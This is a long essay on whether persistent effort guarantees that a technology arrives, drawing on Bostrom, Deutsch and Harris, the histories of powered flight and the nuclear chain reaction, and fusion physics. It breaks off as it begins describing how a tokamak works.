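# Does sustained human effort guarantee that a technology arrives? Fusion power, quantum computing and the forecasting of superintelligent AI

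## The claim that enough effort produces any achievable technology

Philosophers, engineers and forecasters disagree about whether persistence is enough to produce a new technology. Some think humanity will eventually build any technology it keeps working on, if the laws of physics permit it. They often apply this to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Their opponents point to fusion power, the attempt to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists have worked on fusion for generations, but the dates its supporters announced for its arrival have passed, and nobody can yet buy a fusion power plant. The blog Energy Skeptic doubts that fusion will ever be commercial.

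The two sides often answer different questions. People who predict that a technology will arrive "eventually" are not predicting that it will arrive in the next thirty years, so a promise broken thirty years ago does not prove them wrong. The claim about effort also has several versions, some much stronger than others.

### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and calls it the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

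Bostrom writes about capabilities, meaning what people become able to do, and several different machines may provide the same capability. If solar panels and batteries one day gave everyone cheap electricity around the clock, humanity would have that capability even if no engineer ever built a fusion plant. The condition that research continues applies to science and technology as a whole, so it would still hold if every fusion laboratory in the world closed for a century, as long as research went on in other fields.

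Popular versions of the claim drop these limits. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, extends it to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. The entry's edit history shows that an editor removed the words "important basic" from an earlier wording. The shorter claim is far bolder and much less plausible. Physics presumably allows people to carve a small asteroid into the shape of a teapot, and if nobody ever learns how, the shorter claim is false. This example doesn't refute Bostrom's wording, which covers only important basic capabilities, although he leaves "important" and "basic" rather loose.

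Bostrom starts from the idea that the order of research affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does. He asks the reader to picture sand pouring into a large box of finite volume, where the sand is research effort and the box is all the basic capabilities that technology could provide. The direction of the stream determines where the piles grow first, but the box will fill if the pouring continues. Bostrom says researchers could still reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding could make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

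The picture illustrates the conjecture well but does little to support it, because it depends on sand being able to reach every corner, and a box with a sealed compartment would never fill. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false and describes two ways this could happen. Some capability might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that endless effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do it, even while research continues on other things.

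Bostrom argues later in the same paper that neither case is likely to hold back human development in general. There he is arguing against the idea that technology will level off permanently before it produces what he calls a posthuman condition. He lists several criteria for this condition, including a life expectancy above 500 years and a population above a trillion, and meeting any one of them is enough.

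Bostrom argues that if a goal requires a great many steps and each is feasible, the number of steps shows only that the work will take a long time. A real barrier would have to be something that engineers cannot divide into feasible steps. His example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from parts tested separately. He mentions writers who think such barriers exist, including Jaron Lanier, who has argued that software development has run into one. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic. He adds that biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence are all possible ways to reach the same condition, so a barrier would have to stop every one of them to prevent it.

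That last reply is strong where many technologies lead to the same end, but it doesn't support a prediction that one particular machine will be built. If a barrier stopped only fusion, the fusion plant would never arrive, even though Bostrom's broad forecast would be unaffected.

Bostrom argues that unwillingness would stop technological development only if humanity gave it up everywhere and permanently. No country or underground movement could continue, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, might transform human life as deeply as the technologies it was meant to prevent. This argument, too, fits technology in general better than a single product, because people can lose interest in one machine without any worldwide agreement.

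### Deutsch on knowledge and Harris on progress

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing in the 1980s, makes a claim that sounds like Bostrom's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) says that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". He grants that a simple fusion reactor is beyond present technology, but notes that physicists are confident that no law forbids one and concludes that only know-how is missing.

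Deutsch claims that only physical law and ignorance could stop people from solving a problem, though readers often take this for a prediction that they will solve it. When he calls problems soluble, he means that the right knowledge would solve them, which does not imply that anyone will acquire it. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* states that humanity can solve its problems but is not guaranteed to. Deutsch also holds that nobody can foresee the future of civilisation, because the knowledge that will shape it does not exist yet, so citing him in support of a forecast conflicts with his own view.

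Deutsch applies his division to transformations "in a given time with given resources". Physics may therefore allow a fusion reactor at some price, but not at a price that an electricity company would pay.

Deutsch was more guarded in *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, which lists among the open controversies whether people can ever build a controlled fusion reactor or a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states. He compared the quarrel about quantum computers to glove puppets contradicting each other, since neither side could appeal to laws of physics. He hoped that a future theory of which objects can be constructed, and from what resources, would settle such questions, but he suspected that engineers would settle the quantum case first by building the machine. If the experts have no physical law to appeal to, nobody can simply use physics to determine which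 technologies are achievable.

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris makes the version of this claim that most directly concerns AI. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people stop improving intelligent machines, which Harris thinks could only result from a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, the machines keep improving every year until they are smarter than their builders.

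Harris bases the argument on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines because intelligence is so valuable, and that humans are not at or near the peak of possible intelligence. Given these, he says, the speed of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

That step is a mistake as it stands, because progress can continue forever without reaching a given level. Suppose a machine scores 50 on a scale of ability where humans score 100. It gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and each later gain is half the one before. The machine improves every year, but its total gain approaches 40, so its score approaches 90 and never reaches 100. Harris must also assume that the gains do not shrink too quickly, which is a claim about the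 rate of progress after all. There are reasons specific to AI for thinking he may be right, but unending progress does not prove it.

The two doors also leave out ordinary reasons for stopping. People may find a cheaper substitute, lose their funding or face a legal ban, while civilisation goes on. Harris would answer that intelligence is too valuable for any of this to happen, but that argument is specific to AI and doesn't extend to less valuable technologies.

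### From likely premises to an uncertain conclusion

Anyone who argues from effort to arrival relies on four premises, whether or not they state them:

- the technology is possible, in that no law of physics rules it out;
- effort lasts for as long as the work requires;
- effort finds a path from present tools to the finished machine; and
- someone wants the result enough to build it at the price it turns out to have.

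A technology can be physically possible without anyone knowing how to build it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) discusses strong nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with molecular precision. Preliminary studies suggested that known physics allowed it, but Bostrom wrote that the problem of "bootstrapping" remained, because the first such machines are hard to make without already having machines of that kind.

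It helps to call a technology achievable only if the laws of physics allow it and humans have some path to it. Often nobody knows whether a technology is achievable until somebody has built it. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses calculation and simulation to study machines that nobody can make yet. He considers it arguably the best available way to judge feasibility, but admits that it will not always give a definite answer.

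Each premise may be likely while the conclusion remains quite uncertain. Take a technology that physicists agree is possible, and suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 chance that effort lasts. If it lasts, there is a 0.8 chance that it finds a path. If it finds one, there is a 0.9 chance that someone wants the result enough to build it. The chance that all three things happen is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

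or about 0.65. There is roughly one chance in three that the technology never arrives, although every premise was a good bet. To reach a conclusion with 95% confidence from three equally likely premises, one would need about 98.3% confidence in each. For a guarantee, every number would have to be exactly 1.

Because the premises are connected, multiplying their probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Strong demand sustains funding, for example, so effort is likely to last on a technology that many people want. Estimating the premises separately and multiplying the results could easily give a figure that is too low.

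A defender of the conjecture can also reply that there may be several paths. If three independent approaches each have a 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so persistence can improve the odds. But approaches to the same machine are seldom independent. If the main uncertainty is whether anyone can make a material that all three need, they will probably succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is nearer to 0.5 than to 0.875.

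Allowing more time makes it easier to find a path to the technology, but it also makes the premise that effort will last harder to satisfy. Funding is much easier to sustain for twenty years than for four hundred.

### Whose effort it is

Separate firms, governments and laboratories develop a technology, each with its own budget and reasons, although the phrase "humanity keeps working on it" suggests one agent with one aim. A company can go bankrupt, a ministry can decide to spend its money on something else, and a laboratory that set out to make electricity may end up studying plasma for its own sake. When people say that humanity has pursued a technology for seventy years, they may be adding together many short projects with different goals.

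This division of effort can make development harder to stop. In a shorter article with the same title as the 2009 paper, Bostrom observes that when one country halted growth in the past, others continued and gained enough advantage to invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agent at the top, which would have no outside competitor. Harris makes a similar point when he says that the companies and governments building AI are likely to see themselves as in a race.

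Competition can also pull effort away from a technology. Harris himself expects that in a race, the easier task will get done first, so people will build powerful AI before they learn to join it safely to the human brain. Similarly, an electricity company has no reason to wait for fusion if another source of power is cheaper, and a government that wants a result before the next election will prefer a project that can deliver one.

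Having many actors protects a technology from being abandoned only if they have different reasons for continuing. Bostrom raised a similar problem when he asked whether advanced civilisations would colonise space. He thought it would be extraordinary if none of billions of civilisations ever tried, but then considered that they might all converge on the same decision, perhaps because their AI systems had all found the same good reason to stay at home. In that case, having more civilisations would not make colonisation more likely. Firms and states can converge too. If a machine costs more than it earns, every investor who calculates the return will reach the same conclusion.

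Bostrom's conjecture is less vulnerable to these problems than the popular claim, because he requires only that research in general continues. Researchers may revive an abandoned programme once better computers or materials have made the job easy. But this also means he can't say when a technology will arrive. To predict a particular machine within a particular century, a forecaster has to ask who will fund it and why they would keep funding it.

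### What counts as arrival

People also disagree about whether a technology has arrived even when they agree on all the facts, because "arrived" has at least three meanings. It can mean a demonstration, in which the technology works once, a practical machine, which does its intended job reliably at an affordable cost, or wide use, in which many people have the technology and use it.

Fusion shows how far a demonstration can be from a practical machine. The hydrogen bomb releases fusion energy, so in that sense people demonstrated large-scale fusion long ago, but a bomb can't run a power station. A laboratory experiment that produced more energy than it consumed would be a demonstration closer to the goal. A practical machine would be a plant that sold electricity at a competitive price for thirty years. Supporters of a technology tend to celebrate demonstrations when critics are asking about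 a practical machine.

Bostrom says plainly that humanity may obtain a capability and never use it, so his conjecture does not predict wide use. It is less clear whether "obtain" requires a practical machine or only a demonstration, though an "important basic capability" would normally work more than once.

The other distinction is between "ever" and "by a given date". The chance that a technology arrives by 2050 can never exceed the chance that it ever arrives, and may be much smaller. A person could consistently give a technology a 90% chance of coming eventually and a 2% chance of coming by 2050. Missed deadlines count heavily against the people who set them, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the technology will come one day. The strength of that evidence has to be calculated.

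Bostrom asks sceptics who doubt a technology because it is difficult whether they mean that it will not come in 50 years, in 200, or in 10,000. He adds that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. For example, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be after one hour, even when she is certain to have arrived after five. This comparison assumes a known destination and a road that leads there, but whether there is any way to build an unproven technology is part of the dispute.

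### When the claim becomes empty

The claim that enough effort produces any achievable technology can easily become impossible to disprove. Suppose researchers work on a machine for two centuries and fail. A defender can reply that they have not worked long enough. If everyone then gives up, the defender can say that the effort ceased, so the claim no longer applies. If someone proves that the machine could never have worked, the defender can say that it was not achievable. No failure can count against the claim if it sets no time limit and success is the only test of whether a technology was achievable.

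A *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* on the site GreaterWrong explains that Deutsch thinks a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. A theory that could explain any outcome doesn't explain the one that happened. The excuses in the last paragraph fail Deutsch's own standard because they are very easy to vary.

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises a related objection to Deutsch, that his claim looks like a tautology if it means that people can solve a problem once they know how. The essay replies that Deutsch is denying the existence of barriers other than the laws of physics, and that other people do believe in such barriers. Some scientists, for example, suspect that parts of reality are beyond human understanding, as relativity is beyond a chimpanzee's. This reply shows that Deutsch's claim has content, but the claim is about what could be done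 and gives a forecaster no dates or probabilities.

Bostrom is also right that his conjecture is not true by definition, since he can describe worlds where it would be false. But nobody living in such a world could find out by waiting, because at any date the capability might still arrive later. The conjecture could be true, and even reasonable to believe, but no finite record of failures can refute it.

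A version that history could count against needs more detail, and its supporters would have to supply the detail before they know the outcome. They would have to:

- give evidence that the technology is achievable which does not depend on its later success, such as a calculation from accepted physics, an example in nature or a small working model;
- say how much effort is enough, in money or in years of skilled work;
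- name the sense of arrival, whether demonstration, practical machine or wide use; and
- set a date.

A testable version of the claim would be that any machine with a sound design on paper and fifty years of serious funding will become practical within those fifty years. A single machine that met those conditions and did not become practical would refute it. Testing the weaker claim that most such machines become practical would require many cases.

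Such a test produces a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, things of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. To take another invented example, if a historian found forty technologies that met the conditions in 1950, and thirty of them had become practical machines by 2000, the base rate would be 75%. The historian would have to draw up the list from what people knew and were working on in 1950, because a list from memory would include successes like the aeroplane and the transistor but leave out forgotten projects.

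The choice of reference class can change a forecast considerably. Fusion power can be described as a machine that physics appears to allow, a way of generating electricity, or a very large and expensive engineering project. Each description puts it in a different class, and these classes may have quite different success rates. Superintelligent AI is even harder to classify, because it is software in one respect but has no close precedent in another. A forecaster who uses a base rate therefore has to justify the choice of class as well as the count of successes within it.

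## Powered flight and nuclear fission: technologies that arrived despite expert doubt

The best historical evidence that persistence works comes from technologies that experts dismissed only a few years before somebody achieved them. The usual examples are powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction.

### The Wright brothers and their rivals

In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. For the next century nobody built one that could carry a person in controlled, powered flight. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

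Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had the most official support. His unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and the US War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a pilot. His crew launched it by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and again on 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. After the first crash, the New York Times guessed in an editorial that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made their first powered flights nine days after Langley's second crash.

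Langley put most of his effort into his engine, which was excellent, but his aircraft was fragile and hard to control, and his pilot had never flown. The Wrights divided the problem into parts and began with control. They twisted the wings to tilt the machine from side to side, linked this to a movable rudder, and practised on gliders before they added an engine.

Their glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Engineers at the time used the formula

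lift = k × V² × S × C,

where V is the speed, S is the wing area, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of k was 0.005. The Wrights concluded that it was about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by half. That explained part of the shortfall. To explain the rest they made a wind tunnel out of a wooden box, and within a few weeks they had measured the lift of well over a hundred small wings. They designed their 1902 glider from these measurements and made between 700 and 1,000 glides in it that autumn. They then designed propellers as rotating wings, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a light twelve-horsepower engine.

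The longest of the Wright brothers' four flights on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. Less than two years later, by October 1905, their third machine could turn, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour, which made it the first practical powered aeroplane, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. The brothers then stopped flying until 1908, and Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reports that their secrecy made many people doubt them. Some people were still sceptical about powered flight nearly five years after the first flights. One visitor to Wilbur's flights in France recalls in the memoir *Wilbur Wright* that he went to see what he had "hitherto doubted".

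Wilbur had been a sceptic too. In a speech to French aviators in November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that being wrong had made him distrust his own predictions. Some biographies give the figure as a thousand years. The fifty-year figure is better evidence because it comes from Wilbur himself, although he was telling a self-deprecating story at a celebration. His pessimism in 1901 was understandable, since the glider had performed far worse than the best available theory predicted and he could not know that the fault lay largely in figures he could correct in a few weeks.

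Wright was still making some predictions before that speech. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a 1908 letter to a fellow experimenter, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted with some satisfaction that French rivals had promised to surpass him in three months and failed. But Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. French builders had seen descriptions of the Wright gliders, so their work was only partly independent. Even so, flight would probably have arrived within a few years of 1903 if the Wrights had never worked on it.

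### What Rutherford said about moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was the world's leading nuclear physicist in 1933. On 11 September that year, he famously told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that atomic energy was "moonshine".

Reporters recorded Rutherford's remark differently. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, quotes him as limiting his claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London Times, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), had him call the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, omitted the qualification and called hopes of producing energy this way "the merest moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting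 of the Atom* (1933), based on a cable to New Zealand, announced "a theory exploded" and told readers that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that Rutherford's sayings change with time and country and often lose their context.

Rutherford was commenting on a new machine at his laboratory that fired protons at lithium. He was right about that method because, as Badash and colleagues explain, only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but accelerating all the other protons used far more than the hits released.

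But the editors' notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote another statement, from a 1939 biography, in which Rutherford said people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford deliberately played the subject down because he feared a terrible weapon. Rutherford did say publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release this energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But he also reassured a friend privately that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened on Earth long ago, which suggests that his doubts were real. That argument was unsound, because it had happened. In 1972 French nuclear scientists, investigating a shortage of uranium-235 that analysts had noticed at an enrichment plant, found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained natural chain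 reactions about two billion years earlier.

Rutherford's fame makes expert opinion look more united than it was. The chemist Frederick Soddy had lectured since the early 1900s on the vast energy inside atoms, and by the First World War was convinced that people would one day control it. Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, told the British Association in 1922 that releasing this energy might become humanity's greatest achievement. Soddy imagined speeding up radioactive decay, and Aston imagined turning hydrogen into helium. Both were right that people would learn to harness atomic energy, but they first did so through fission, which neither man had described.

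### Szilard's idea and Fermi's ten per cent

In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the moonshine speech. He later recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each generation of reactions could be twice as large as the last. One reaction would lead to about a thousand after ten generations and about a million after twenty.

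Szilard spent five years failing to find an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium because of an incorrect published value for the mass of helium. His 1934 patent application already mentioned uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to be of interest. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost £2,000, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. On 21 December 1938, after another candidate, indium, had failed, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

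That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. They were trying to identify the products of bombarding uranium and had no plans for a power source. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter. Directed effort had stopped just as research with a different purpose supplied the missing fact. This fits Bostrom's version of the claim much better than the popular one, in which people succeed because they keep working on the machine they want. Bostrom's version requires only that research in general continues.

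Szilard now expected that splitting uranium would release more neutrons. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, was less hopeful. Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to talk to him, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, then put it at ten per cent, and Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

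The only source for this conversation is Szilard's own account, recorded about twenty years later. Popular retellings simplify the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, goes straight from Southampton Row in 1933 to Fermi's reply. It omits the five years of failure and doesn't make clear that Fermi was answering a question about fission in 1939.

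The first part of the question took about a month to settle. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group and a group in Paris also found them.

This outcome doesn't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate. A forecaster who gives ten events a ten per cent chance each should expect one of them to happen. Fermi set up his own experiment despite his doubts, so his low estimate didn't slow the work.

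A self-sustaining reaction was still far from certain. It depended on the reproduction factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first large test structure at Columbia, made of graphite blocks and cans of uranium oxide, had a factor of 0.87, so a thousand fissions would dwindle to about 250 after ten generations. The physicists removed the cans and obtained purer materials, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago raised the factor just above 1 in a larger "pile" of graphite and uranium. Anderson, who worked on the pile, credited Szilard with inventing the chain reaction and Fermi with building it.

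The best possible multiplication factor for natural uranium in graphite was only about 1.1. If uranium had released slightly fewer neutrons, this design could not have worked however carefully it was built, and the physicists would have had to separate uranium's isotopes, which was much harder. Nobody could have learned this from general principles in 1933. Most physicists remained cautious even after fission was known. Badash and colleagues find that in 1939 nuclear physicists expected that any weapon would be built by the next generation, but the United States used two in 1945.

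### Failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), described two ways experts go wrong about the future. In a failure of nerve, they have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. His example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the years around the Wrights' success that no combination of known materials and forces could produce a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, experts reason correctly from what they know but do not allow for a decisive fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group because fission was still unknown when Rutherford died in 1937.

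Clarke's warning is a good reason not to treat "I can't see how" as proof of impossibility. It is much less useful for deciding which doubts to reject, because Clarke chose his examples knowing how they had turned out. Experts who dismissed perpetual-motion machines could not see how to build one either, and they were right, so experts can express the same doubt whether or not a discovery is coming.

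### Inventions made more than once

Sociologists have offered more systematic evidence than a few mistaken expert predictions. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, drawing on histories of mathematics, the sciences and mechanical invention. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both reached the theory of natural selection.

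Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend on mental ability and on the existing stock of knowledge and tools. They thought the distribution of ability changes little between centuries, so changes in the stock must explain when inventions appear. They asked whether the steamboat wasn't inevitable once boats and steam engines existed. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) compared the growth of this stock to compound interest, because each invention adds to the material for later ones. He also described obstacles, including vested interests and the difficulty of invention itself.

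The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He held that scientists normally make the same discovery independently of one another, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if that person had not published first. Scientists act as if they believe this when they hurry to publish before their rivals. Merton still left room for genius, since he thought a great scientist made many discoveries that would otherwise have required many lesser scientists. This partly settles a disagreement that Campbell records. Rutherford said that science rests on the "combined wisdom of thousands", and his former colleague A. S. Russell objected that physics needs big advances which only great men can make.

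Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared their counts with a simple model in which a thousand people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. The expected share of apples that exactly n people reach for is e⁻¹/n!, where e is about 2.718.

| People reaching for the same apple | Expected number of apples | Merton and Barber's cases |
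|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | cannot be counted |
| One | 368 | outside the study |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits well for small groups but poorly in the last row, presumably because some problems attract far more researchers than others. In the model, chance produces frequent duplication when many people search among discoveries within reach, but nobody touches 368 of the apples. Someone may pick those later, so duplication is compatible with long delays.

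A larger limitation of the lists is that they include only inventions that somebody made. If inventors pursued 1,000 goals, of which 300 were achievable, and two inventors reached each of those 300, a historian would compile an impressive list of 300 double inventions. The list would be the same if the inventors had pursued 7,000 hopeless goals instead of 700. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of counting only the successes because the failures left less trace.

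Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that if one inventor had failed, another would have succeeded. Three groups detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, so Szilard was plainly not indispensable by March 1939. But simultaneous invention is not evidence that people find everything they look for. You On AI Field Guide's *148 Simultaneous Inventions* overlooks this difference when it calls recent language models "structurally inevitable" because competing groups developed them at nearly the same time. The steamboat question has the same weakness, because it assumes that the boat and the engine already exist. In 1934 Szilard had neutrons but no element suitable for a chain reaction, and he could not tell whether one existed.

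### What the two cases had in common

Flight and the chain reaction were both easy to test. The Wrights could check many times a day whether a glider carried its pilot and responded to the controls. Szilard needed an afternoon to detect the neutrons his idea depended on. The builders could also measure how far they had to go. Lift had to exceed weight and the reproduction factor had to exceed 1, so even a disappointing result showed what to improve.

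The Wrights could pay for quick trials themselves, and Orville later estimated that they had spent about $1,000 by the time of the first flights. The Chicago pile needed far more money than its inventor could raise, but war made governments willing to pay more. A participant quoted in Time's *What the Physicist Saw* said the team was "running frightened of the Germans". The physicists' first federal grant was $6,000, and by the end of 1945 the American bomb programme had spent about $2 billion.

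Early versions of both technologies were also useful. The Wrights' first aeroplane had little practical use, but their third was a practical machine, and the US Army bought one of its successors in 1909. The Chicago pile produced about half a watt at first, enough to give its sponsors the proof they wanted that larger reactors could make plutonium for bombs.

Generating electricity, the use that Rutherford had doubted, took longer. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. Calder Hall in England began supplying the public grid in 1956, twenty-three years after the moonshine speech. Its main purpose was to make plutonium for British weapons, so it did not have to cover its costs by selling electricity.

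## Fusion power: how it works and how close experiments have come

The two light nuclei that join in fusion both have a positive charge, unlike the neutrons that drive fission, so they repel each other more strongly the closer they come. The strong nuclear force, which holds nuclei together, overcomes this repulsion only when they almost touch.

The nuclei must therefore collide at very high speed. Firing a beam of nuclei at a cold target wastes nearly all the energy, as it did in Rutherford's experiments. In a hot gas, a nucleus that misses keeps its energy and can collide again, so fusion researchers heat all the fuel. They measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where one keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of free nuclei and electrons.

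### Deuterium and tritium

Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily than other fuels. A pair of them turns into a helium nucleus and a neutron:

deuterium + tritium → helium (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV).

The total of 17.6 MeV (17,600 keV) is nearly two hundred times the energy needed to heat the two nuclei and their electrons to 15 keV, so the fuel can release more energy than was used to heat it even if only a small part of it burns. A gram of the mixture releases more energy than ten tonnes of coal.

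The helium nucleus is charged, so magnets can keep it in the plasma, where it gives up its energy and helps keep the fuel hot. The neutron flies straight out with 80% of the reaction's energy. A power plant would surround the plasma with a thick blanket to stop the neutrons and use the resulting heat to make steam. The blanket would contain lithium, because a neutron that hits lithium can produce tritium. Tritium is very scarce in nature and half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so a plant would have to make its own.

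The Sun has released energy through fusion for billions of years, but it is a poor model for a power plant. The temperature at its centre is about 1.3 keV, and its fuel, ordinary hydrogen, fuses so slowly that a cubic metre of the core produces less than 300 watts, which is less heat than the same volume of human bodies gives off. The Sun shines brightly because it is enormous, and its own gravity holds the fuel in place. A plant on Earth needs a much faster reaction and another way to hold the fuel.

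The hydrogen bomb, the other proof that fusion is possible, burns much the same fuel as planned power plants would. But it uses a fission bomb to compress and heat that fuel, and no power plant could contain the explosion. A plant has to release the energy steadily or in very small explosions.

### Lawson's condition

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell, worked out the conditions a plasma would need to produce useful energy. His report stayed secret until 1957. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), two researchers at the US Department of Energy, go through his reasoning in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

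Lawson first calculated how hot the plasma must be for fusion to heat it faster than it cools by radiation. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, which cools the plasma, while the helium nuclei from fusion heat it. Both effects grow with the square of the density, so temperature alone determines which is larger. For deuterium and tritium, they balance at 4.3 keV. Below that temperature, the fuel cools even if it loses no heat in any other way.

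Real plasmas also leak heat. Physicists describe the leak by the confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to lose as much heat as it contains. A heated plasma can last much longer than this, just as a badly insulated house can stay warm all winter with the heating on, although its heat escapes within an hour. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a particular design sometimes overstate their results by using the pulse length instead of the confinement time.

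A plasma ignites when the helium nuclei replace all the heat it loses, so that the operators could switch off the external heating. If one ignores the X-rays, the condition for each cubic metre is

(n²/4) × R × E ≥ 3nT/τ,

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, τ is the confinement time, E is the helium nucleus's 3.5 MeV, and R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. The left side is the heating, with n²/4 because half the nuclei are deuterium and half are tritium. The right side is the plasma's heat content divided by the time it takes to escape. Rearranging this and multiplying by T gives

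n × T × τ ≥ 12T²/(R × E).

Between 10 and 20 keV, R rises roughly as T², so the right side hardly changes and researchers can aim for a single value of the left side, which they call the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu include the X-rays and find that ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. A mixture of deuterium and a light form of helium, which would produce far fewer neutrons, needs a triple product about eighteen times as high.

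Suppose a plasma has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 15 keV and a confinement time of 2 seconds. Its triple product is

10²⁰ × 15 × 2 = 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³,

which is just enough. This plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air and more than ten times as hot as the centre of the Sun. If its heat escaped in half a second, the triple product would fall to 7.5 × 10²⁰, and the operators would need four times the density to make up for it.

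Density and confinement time can make up for each other in this way, but neither can make up for low temperature. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico crushes a small metal cylinder of fuel with a huge electric current. It has reached a triple product above 10²¹, about a third of the ignition value, but the fuel was at only 2.6 keV, too cold to ignite at any density.

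### Magnetic and inertial confinement

The most successful magnetic machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s. It works in five steps:

1. Pumps empty the chamber, and the operators let in a little deuterium and tritium gas.
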